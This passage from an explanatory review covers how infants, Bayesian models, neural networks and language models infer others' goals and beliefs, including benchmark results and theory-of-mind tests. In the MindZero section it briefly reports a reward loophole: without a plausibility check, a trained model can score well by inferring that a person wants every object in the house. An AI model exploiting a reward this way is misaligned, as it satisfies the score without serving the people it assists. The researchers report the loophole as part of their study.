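Leaving out beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires. The movement rule did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers had fitted ten numbers to people's answers. It did much worse than the full model (0.61 versus 0.91) in a second experiment, in which people had to work out from the student's search where hidden food carts were. The results are also limited as a guide to real behavior, because the researchers left out five films in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent.

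People can also draw conclusions from what someone doesn't bother to find out. An explorer who ignores a treasure map might already know where the treasure is, or might think the map is useless or too much trouble to fetch. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, asked 40 adults to judge what such an explorer knew and how much the explorer expected to learn from the map. A model that compares the value of information with the effort of getting it matched their answers well (a correlation of 0.86). Varga's 14-month-olds looked longer when a character sought information it already had, but the adults made finer distinctions.

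### Recovering a reward from behavior

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, how to infer a program's goals from its behavior. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores what it does in each situation, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this process with algorithms that start from behavior and look for a reward function that would make that behavior optimal.

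A reward function can express more than a single goal. For example, it can represent that a driver wants to get home soon but will accept a slightly longer drive to avoid the motorway. It is also more useful than a record of what the driver did, because a machine that has learned her preferences can look for another route when the road is closed, while one that only copies her route has no guidance.

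Ng and Russell found that many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, because no action is then better than any other. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This lets the algorithm pick an answer, but the behavior itself doesn't show that the answer is right.

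### Why behavior alone can't settle what someone wants

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behavior was optimal, but people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing how rational someone is. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's rewards into behavior, including all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both the planner and the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behavior with the right planner.

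The example of the two boxes shows how much depends on the assumptions. The woman makes the same reach in every row:

| How often she reaches correctly for what she wants | What she believes about the boxes | Probability that she wants the toy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | She knows about the swap | 0.10 |
| 90% | She has no idea and guesses | 0.50 |
| 90% | She probably has her old belief (0.95) | 0.86 |
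| 10% | She probably has her old belief (0.95) | 0.14 |

Watching her for longer wouldn't rule out the last row, even though it seems absurd, because a woman who wants the ball and picks the wrong box 90% of the time behaves exactly like one who wants the toy and picks the right box 90% of the time. This ambiguity remains even if the observer can predict everything she will do. Some other ambiguities are harmless, such as whether all the rewards should be twice as large, and others disappear when the observer sees the person in enough different situations.

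Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some useless explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. For example, the woman might want nothing and follow a fixed program, or she might want to do exactly what she does at each moment. Each explanation requires only a description of her behavior and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. Reversing both her wants and her planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation.

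The proof that the useless explanations are simple applies to any reasonable computer language, though "reasonable" has no settled definition. The claim that the true explanation is more complex rests on a plausible but informal argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation alone. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share some assumptions of this kind.

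Many methods assume that people usually choose the best action and otherwise make random errors. This assumption fails when the errors are systematic. If someone keeps buying cigarettes while trying to quit, each purchase will raise the probability such a method assigns to smoking being what he wants.

### Which assumptions infants can suggest

Research on infants is one place to look for these shared assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built several infant findings into an inverse planning model. The model performed nearly perfectly on most of a set of tests based on infant experiments. It starts with the assumptions that agents seek objects, differ in which objects they prefer, and are more or less efficient. It then learns each agent's preferences and β from a few examples.

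The assumption that agents act efficiently, which provides the model's likelihood, has the best support from infant studies. It is less clear whether infants, like the model, adjust how much efficiency they expect from each agent. The 12-month-olds who had watched a circle jump for no reason formed no expectation about its next move, which suggests that they do. But the six-month-olds tested by Liu and Spelke expected an efficient jump even from a ball that had previously moved inefficiently. A machine should probably adjust its expectations for each agent, since people differ in how carefully they plan.

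A machine that infers goals can use the expectation that people reach for objects, not places, as a prior. Without it, the machine would learn as little from an ambiguous reach as the three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study did. Infants also don't assume that one person's goal is shared by another, which supports modelling each user's preferences separately.

Other findings follow from Bayes' rule without any further assumption. Infants don't infer a preference when an agent has only one object to choose. The model doesn't either, because the agent would go to that object whatever it preferred. Likewise, once the model counts effort against an action, the effort an agent makes to reach a goal is evidence of how much it values that goal.

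A machine does not have to copy infants' limitations. In Feiman and colleagues' study, infants learned little about the object that a hand kept avoiding, but an AI assistant should notice what its user always turns down.

The false-belief experiments are much less useful to a programmer. A programmer can reasonably assume that people act on what they last saw or heard, but the evidence for this comes from adults and older children. The experiments with 15-month-olds add little because they are hard to replicate. Infants' supposed preference for helpers is no use here either, because it concerns whom infants like, not how they work out what someone wants.

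Even the best infant findings show only what infants expect people to do, not whether people actually do it. The agents in these experiments usually have one or two visible goals and little else to do. It is safer to assume that someone reaching over a barrier is acting efficiently than to assume the same of someone planning a career.

### Language models and inverse planning

In older inverse planning models, a researcher had to list the possible goals and describe the environment by hand. Recent systems use language models for this, and many of them do the final calculation with Bayes' rule.

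*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to written stories. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them while she isn't looking. Kavya then starts making a bouquet with the roses. The system first considered only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought they were fresh. Because this was too uncertain, it added her action and her goal, which suggest that she thought the roses were fresh, since she would be unlikely to use roses she thought were ruined.

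The system answered an average of 81% of questions correctly across five sets of tests, while GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, answered 63% correctly by itself. But the system sometimes includes irrelevant possibilities, estimates probabilities poorly when several possibilities are alike, or leaves out a relevant mental state. It also must query the language model many times for each question, which makes it slow and expensive.

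*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can interpret films as well as text. A language model reads the instructions and writes a small program describing the environment and the agent. An inverse planner then calculates what the agent probably wants and believes. A single sentence in the instructions can therefore change how the system interprets a film, for example by stating that each key opens every door of its color.

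The researchers tested the system on the food truck films and several other sets of puzzles. Its answers were closer to people's judgments than the answers of OpenAI's o3, a much larger model. When the language model wrote the same kind of program but guessed the answer instead of running the planner, its answers matched people's judgments significantly less well, so the explicit calculation contributed to the result. The researchers had to tell the system which actions were possible and how big the grid was. The test also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about what an agent wants.

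Some behavior may not need a goal to explain it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model to write short programs that might produce someone's behavior, and Bayes' rule to find the ones that fit best. This is close to a lean reading of infants' expectations, in which infants predict behavior without attributing goals. Such a program may be enough to predict that someone will make coffee at eight, but it is less help in predicting how she will get coffee if the machine breaks.

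### Assistants that act on a guess

Answering questions about a finished story is easier than helping someone who is still in the middle of a task. An assistant has to guess early enough to be useful, and a wrong guess can waste more time than no help at all. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models for this without telling them what anyone's real goal was. The model watches a series of actions, proposes several possible goals *m* and gives each a probability *q*. Its reward during training is:

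Σ q × [log P(actions | m) + log P(m)] − Σ q × log q

The first sum is high when the proposed goals are plausible and explain the actions. The second part rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals. For any given set of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match Bayes' rule, so in the example of the two doors the best output is 0.88 and 0.12. Once trained, the model can output such probabilities directly, without running a planner each time.

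The researchers measured how much faster a person or simulated person finished a task with help. In the grid, the task was to bring two colored blocks together, and in the household, it was a chore such as setting the table:

| Model that guesses the goal | Grid, simulated person | Household, simulated person | Household, 12 real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
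| Small Qwen3 model, trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

In the grid, the two large models changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block in time. Because help was needed immediately, they had to answer without reasoning at length, and they might have done better with more time. With real people, Gemini-3-Flash had a slightly higher average than the trained model. The difference was not significant (p = 0.24), but 12 people are too few to show that the two are equally good. The evidence is clearer that training made a small model far more helpful than it had been.

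The household experiments also show why the extra terms in the reward matter. With only one guess at a time, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, and without the reward for keeping possibilities open, it fell to 5.2%. Removing the check on whether a goal was plausible reduced it to 17.0%. Without that check, a model can score well by inferring that the person wants every object in the house, since almost any action fits that goal. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the researchers solved it with an assumption about what people usually want.

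The researchers could easily make this assumption because they had chosen the tasks. People in a real home have many more possible goals. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that existing robots that infer goals need a complete list of those goals in advance, along with past actions labeled by goal. A robot built this way can't anticipate that someone takes cream and sugar until she has added them herself.

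Inferring a person's goal is also harder when the robot and the person see different things. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, but each sees the target from a different side. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do from where they stand and compares the prediction with what they did.

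Phones let researchers collect far more examples of what people do. *Act2Intention* (2026) provides 72,511 intentions linked to more than 700,000 actions in 52 apps, for training and testing assistants that predict what a user is trying to do. Some of this data was generated automatically, so it may not fully reflect how people behave when they get distracted or change their minds.

Recorded data also doesn't capture how an assistant's help changes what the user does next. If the assistant brings plates to the table, the user may lay the table because the plates are there, and her behavior will then seem to confirm the assistant's guess. To address this, *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested seven assistants with simulated users who could respond to them.

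## Infants and machines on the same tests

Researchers can also show a machine the kind of films they show infants, and compare its prediction errors with infants' looking times. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) made a set of films for this purpose, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. In the films, simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid seen from above. Each test starts with eight familiarization films in which an agent behaves consistently, and ends with an expected and an unexpected outcome. As in the original reaching and barrier experiments, the unexpected outcome usually looks more like the familiarization films, so an observer that only compares movements will be more surprised by the expected outcome.

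The version for infants has six tasks:

| Task | Familiarization | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | It goes to that object in a new place | It goes to the other object in the old place |
| Multi-agent | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The first agent goes to the other object |
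| Inaccessible goal | As in the multi-agent task | Agent goes to the other object when barriers enclose the first | It goes to the other object when it could reach either |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes around barriers to an object | It takes an efficient path when the barriers change | It repeats its old path, now a detour |
| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same detours with no barriers in the way | It takes an efficient path | It makes another detour |
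| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key, removes a barrier around an object and goes to the object | It goes straight to the object once nothing blocks it | It goes to the key anyway |

None of these tasks tests whether an observer understands beliefs.

For machines, Gandhi and colleagues replaced looking time with prediction error. A neural network processes the familiarization films and then predicts, step by step, the agent's next move or the next frame of the test film. It passes a pair of test films if its largest error is greater for the unexpected film than for the expected one, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The researchers chose the largest error because other measures, such as the average, gave lower scores. Critics have faulted infant researchers for similar choices, such as when Baillargeon and her colleagues counted only the first 10 seconds of looking in someone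 else's study.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) presented a similar benchmark in the same year, using three-dimensional animations. Its tests include inferring a hidden obstacle from a detour and how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes. It leaves out tools, blocked goals and scenes with more than one agent. The researchers checked it with 300 adults rather than infants. Individual adults rated the film meant to be surprising as the more surprising one about 91% of the time.

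### Infants on the six tasks

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the grid films to 11-month-olds over video calls. Their first experiment used only the two tasks with the most consistent support from earlier research, with 26 infants and 24 sessions per task. Infants looked longer when the agent went to a new object (p = 0.040) and when it took an inefficient path (p = 0.016). (The second p-value doesn't match the F of 2.60 printed beside it, but it would fit if 2.60 were a t-value.)

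The second experiment was larger and preregistered. It included 58 infants and 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks:

| Task | Sessions | Reliably longer looking at the unexpected outcome | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 48 | Yes | 0.049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | No (longer at the expected one) | 0.071 |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No | 0.891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Yes | 0.008 |
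| Inefficient agent | 49 | No | 0.119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No | 0.853 |

Across all six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at the unexpected outcomes (p = 0.133). A p-value of 0.049 is also weak evidence when there are six tests. But infants passed the same two tasks they had passed in the first experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the infants' failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected film, so infants may have looked at it because it was new. Earlier experiments in which infants did tie goals to individuals showed the new person in both outcomes. In the inaccessible-goal task, the barriers changed before the test, and infants may have thought the agent was now in a different place where its old goal no longer applied. In the instrumental task, infants had no experience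 with the key, whereas infants who understand that someone pulls a cloth to get the toy on it already know what pulling a cloth does.

The inefficient-agent task is harder to interpret because earlier experiments disagree about whether infants expect a wasteful agent to become efficient. In the grid, infants' response to the inefficient agent was not reliable by itself, but it also did not differ reliably from their response to the efficient agent (p = 0.484). Stojnić and colleagues write in their comparison of infants with machines that infants do expect efficiency from a previously inefficient agent, but their data are too weak to show this. In the original benchmark, the opposite answer counts as correct, since a network passes only if its error for a detour is smaller when the agent has made needless detours before.

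"Infant-level" performance on this benchmark therefore doesn't require a high score on every task. If differences in looking time follow a normal distribution, the test statistics for the two tasks on which infants succeeded imply that about 61% of them looked longer at the unexpected outcome in the goal-directed task, and about 66% in the efficient-agent task. These figures are roughly comparable to machine scores, and a network with those scores would seem barely better than guessing. But infants also look away because they are tired or bored, so more of them may have had the expectation than these figures suggest.

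### What the first neural networks learned

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks, all based on a 2018 design that summarizes an agent's past behavior and uses the summary to predict what the agent will do next. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the film. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the benchmark's 28,000 practice episodes and used the rest to check what the networks had learned.

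The practice episodes had the same elements as the tests, but in different combinations. In some, an agent navigated to a single object. In others, it chose between two objects right beside it. Some episodes introduced a new agent partway through to replace the first, and in the rest, an agent trapped by a barrier used a key to get out. None of the training episodes had an unexpected outcome. To pass the goal-directed task, the networks had to combine what they had learned about choosing a nearby object and about crossing the grid.

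The networks predicted new practice episodes well but failed many of the tests. In the goal-directed task, two of them scored 48%, close to chance. These two predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which it had chosen before. The third scored 26%, because it had learned where the agent went instead of which object it chose. Infants who had learned only that the arm goes left would make the same mistake in Woodward's experiment.

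All three networks scored at least 93% at predicting efficient paths. They also scored about 99% on the key task when the test had no barrier. But their scores fell to between 47% and 63% when they had to distinguish a barrier that blocked the object from one that didn't. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a simple rule, that agents go straight to the object.

Stojnić and colleagues compared networks of the same three kinds with the infants by putting prediction errors and looking times on a common scale. The networks' average distance from the infants' results was between 0.297 and 0.492, while an imaginary observer with no expectations was closer, at 0.143. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because infants' looking times differed only slightly, so any strong response by a network adds to its distance, even when the response is correct.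 Even a network that confidently passed every task could be further from the infants than the observer with no expectations.

Stojnić and colleagues also interpreted the infants' and networks' results differently. The video network seemed to pass the inaccessible-goal task, but they attributed this to a simple rule about blocked objects, partly because the network had failed the other tasks about goals. When infants failed the inaccessible-goal and multi-agent tasks, the researchers looked for problems in the films. By the standard they applied to the network, those failures would cast doubt on infants' success in the goal-directed task. The best reason for treating infants more generously is that they have passed versions of these tasks with other displays, while the networks had not.

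### Models with the answers partly built in

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got much better results with their hierarchical Bayesian model, which scored between 96% and 99.7% on the benchmark's five groups of tasks. But they had to build in much more than the assumptions that agents prefer certain objects and act more or less efficiently. The model received the position and type of everything in the grid, so it did not have to interpret the films. It had a planner and a complete description of how the grid works, including how much effort each step takes and what keys do. It kept separate preferences for each agent and assumed that agents ignore objects they can't reach. It calculated how surprising a film was by combining three measures: how much its estimate of the agent's goal changed, how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changed, and how improbable the movements were. The researchers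 set the weights of these measures using artificial examples.

Some of these assumptions nearly state the answer. For example, the inaccessible-goal task tests whether an observer expects an agent to give up on a blocked object, and the model contains a rule that the agent will. The results show that the assumptions are enough to pass the tests, but not how a machine could learn them or whether infants have them. The model is also too successful to be a good description of 11-month-olds, who showed no sign of several of the expectations it contains.

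Shu and colleagues found a similar difference between two systems on their own benchmark. Their Bayesian system, which included a physics simulator and received the objects' positions, scored 96%. When the researchers left one type of test out of its training, it still scored 94% on that type. A neural network given the same positions fell from 86% to 63% on types it hadn't seen. It scored only 5% on one of these, in which the agent either went around a wall or passed straight through it, so it nearly always treated passing through the wall as the less surprising outcome. It had apparently learned that agents take direct paths, but not that walls stop them.

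### Later networks on the grid tasks

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, trained a network that represents each frame as a graph, in which the agent, objects and barriers are points and the links between them encode spatial relations such as "next to". They did not compare the network with the Bayesian model because they considered that model's assumptions too strong and the artificial examples used to tune it too similar to the test set.

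The graph network scored 75% on the multi-agent task, where earlier networks had been at chance. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can tie preferences to particular agents. But it scored only 48.5% on the goal-directed task, so it apparently hadn't learned which object an agent prefers, and it is unclear what preferences it could have tied to particular agents. It may simply have been responding to the appearance of a new agent, as infants may have done in the same task. A further test makes this shortcut more likely. When the researchers kept only the links between neighboring items, the network lost much of its information about where things were, and its score for efficient paths fell from 98% to 32%, but its score on the multi-agent task rose to 98%.

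Networks that use attention, a method for relating different parts of the input to each other, have done better with preferences. A video transformer from 2022 scored about 81% on the goal-directed task. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the film frames alone, and it scored 74%. Both models stayed at chance on the multi-agent task. Li and colleagues' transformer also got the key's role wrong, predicting that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. It had probably learned how long barriers usually last, not what makes them disappear.

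The table compares the infants with four of the models. The percentages are the share of film pairs that a model judged correctly, and the last row averages three versions of the test:

| Expectation | Infants, 11 months | Video network, 2021 | Graph network | Transformer, 2024 | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue objects, not places | Yes | 47.6% | 48.5% | 73.7% | 99.7% |
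| A new agent need not share the first one's goal | No sign | 50.3% | 74.9% | 50.2% | 99.2% |
| An agent may change its goal if something blocks it | No sign | 74.0% | 85.8% | 78.9% | 99.7% |
| Agents take efficient paths | Yes | 99.2% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| An agent that made needless detours may do so again | No sign | 50.1% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 96.6% |
| Agents use a tool only when they need it | No sign | 79.9% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 98.5% |

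Infants did not learn from thousands of practice films, and nobody told them where the objects were. The networks' difficulty with the first row is therefore more informative than their advantage in some of the others. They easily learned that agents take short paths, which almost every practice film showed, but had more trouble learning that the same object remains the goal when it moves.

Li and colleagues added eight tasks about social behavior, including tests of true and false belief. An agent repeatedly goes to one of two rooms to find an object. A second agent then moves the object to the other room, either in front of the first agent or while it is away. The transformer judged 97.5% of the true-belief pairs correctly but only 2.4% of the false-belief pairs. In almost every case, it predicted that the first agent would go to the object's real location. An observer who represents only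 a person's goal would predict the same. Li and colleagues note that the transformer may also not have learned that walls block the agent's view.

In two other tasks, the correct answer is that an agent will approach someone who helped it, or avoid someone who hindered it. The transformer scored 61% and 58%. Li and colleagues based both the belief and the helping tasks on experiments with infants, some of which have replicated poorly. A network that fails these tasks doesn't predict what an adult would, but it may still do as well as a typical infant.

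### Current models that process images

Tests of current multimodal models, which process images and text, have mostly used other tasks. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine leading models from five companies on two tests that psychologists developed for children and adults.

In the first, a figure called the director stands across a table from the viewer, and a partition hides one block from the director. Suppose the viewer sees a small, a medium and a large block, and the large one is hidden from the director. If the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the director must mean the medium one. The models usually identified which blocks the director saw (71% correct), but they chose the right block to move only 12% of the time. On 78% of trials, they chose the block the director couldn't see.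 Seven of the nine models got none of the 12 scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got all of them.

The other models may still be able to take someone else's view into account. When the researchers had them state what the director could see before choosing a block, the average rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0 to 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Several models also did better when allowed to reason before answering. People who think infants understand beliefs similarly argue that three-year-olds have the knowledge but the test makes it hard to use. The results directly support that explanation for some of these models, because changing the instructions was enough to make them succeed. In a version with real objects, adults made the same mistake, reaching for the object the director couldn't see, 24% of the time, compared with 52% for children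 of about six.

The second test used short animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle chased or followed the other. In others, one seemed to coax, mock or trick the other. Models described the animations, and their descriptions received scores from 0 to 5 for how much they referred to intentions. For the animations of coaxing and trickery, the models averaged 2.3. In an earlier study, non-autistic adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. The models' descriptions of the chases were much closer to those of non-autistic adults. So the models seemed to recognize simple goals in the triangles' movements more readily than attempts to influence another mind. However, the models were given each animation as 16 still frames in a single picture, which makes movement hard to follow, and other language models scored the descriptions.

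*Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for intentions. On more than 300 tests, many set in realistic scenes, models did well at understanding what people intended but worse at working out how things looked from another person's position. Larger models were no better at the second task. Realistic scenes contain faces, objects and settings that suggest what someone wants, which the triangles lack. These familiar cues seem to help models much as the sight of a hand helps infants. The models' weakness with perspectives also resembles that of the 14- and 15-month-olds who considered whether a man could see a picture but not whether it looked upside down to him.

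Models may fail some of these tests because they lack basic visual skills, not because they misunderstand goals or minds. *BabyVision* (2026) tested multimodal models on 388 questions about such skills, including tracking objects and telling similar shapes apart, and found that they performed well below humans. A model that can't follow a shape around a grid will fail a test about the shape's goal. Researchers should check that a model has the visual skills a test requires before drawing conclusions about its understanding of goals, just as Spaepen and Spelke checked that infants could tell two dolls apart.

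### False-belief stories for language models

Researchers can give language models the Sally-Anne false-belief test as a written story. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, note that models now pass the standard version. But false-belief stories are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might pass because it has memorized the story or its usual structure.

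Researchers test for this by changing the story. They might, for example, make Sally's basket and Anne's box out of glass. Sally can then see where the marble is when she returns, so a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong. In 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that small changes like this made language models fail. Melanie Sclar and colleagues later generated stories in which characters come and go, move objects and tell each other things, and selected the ones that were hardest for models. On these, GPT-4o answered 9% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. Both models are now old, and the scores don't represent how they did on ordinary stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where models respond to what a character believes, but less reliably than people, and small changes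 can lead them to answer incorrectly.

Failing a changed version doesn't prove that a model has no understanding of belief, since adults sometimes fail changed versions too. When toddlers failed modified versions of the watermelon and caterpillar experiments, defenders of early belief understanding blamed the modifications. The same standard should apply to toddlers and machines, both in weighing that reply and in deciding whether a small change that leaves the logic intact is a fair test. For both, it matters whether the change made the story harder to follow or only removed a shortcut.

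The choice of human baseline also matters. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic developmental experiments into tests for small language models that learn mostly from the kind of language children hear. It cites the watermelon experiment as evidence of what 15-month-olds can do. Since other laboratories have had trouble repeating that experiment, a small model's failure would not show that it is behind a 15-month-old. The answers of four- and five-year-olds are a much more reliable baseline and better suited to a verbal test.

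With a language model, researchers can also look inside to see how it reaches its answer. Sahin and colleagues did this with two fairly small models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They compared three kinds of problem:

- **Belief:** a character misses an object being moved, and the model has to say where the character thinks it is.
- **Photograph:** someone photographs a scene that then changes, and the model has to say what the photograph shows.
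- **Code:** a program stores a list under a second name and then changes the original. If the second name refers to a copy, it keeps the old values. If it refers to the same list, it changes too.

In each case, the correct answer depends on whether something still matches the current state of the world. The researchers took the output of one small component, called an attention head, while the model processed one problem, and inserted it while the model processed a matched problem. They measured how far the model's answer shifted, and repeated this for all 1,920 heads to map which ones mattered for each kind of problem.

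One group of heads, in the middle-to-late layers, responded to whether a belief no longer matched reality. A later group retrieved the answer. The map of the first group for beliefs was very similar to the one for code (a correlation of 0.90) and fairly similar to the one for photographs (0.76). The signals were also partly interchangeable. Adding the signal from photograph problems to belief problems pushed the model towards the other answer about as strongly as the signal from belief problems did. Adding the belief signal to photograph problems had a weaker effect, and the effect was weakest for code.

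The same heads work on Python code, so these models don't seem to rely only on a memorized story about Sally. But much of what the models do is not specific to minds, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether they also do something special for beliefs. In human adults, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs with the same content, which suggests that people use at least some separate processes for beliefs.

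This lean reading of the models' success has a counterpart for infants. A toddler could notice that a woman's information about a toy is out of date without understanding that she has a belief. The toy-crane experiment comes closest to a photograph test for infants, and its result is what we would expect if they were tracking outdated information rather than what somebody thinks.
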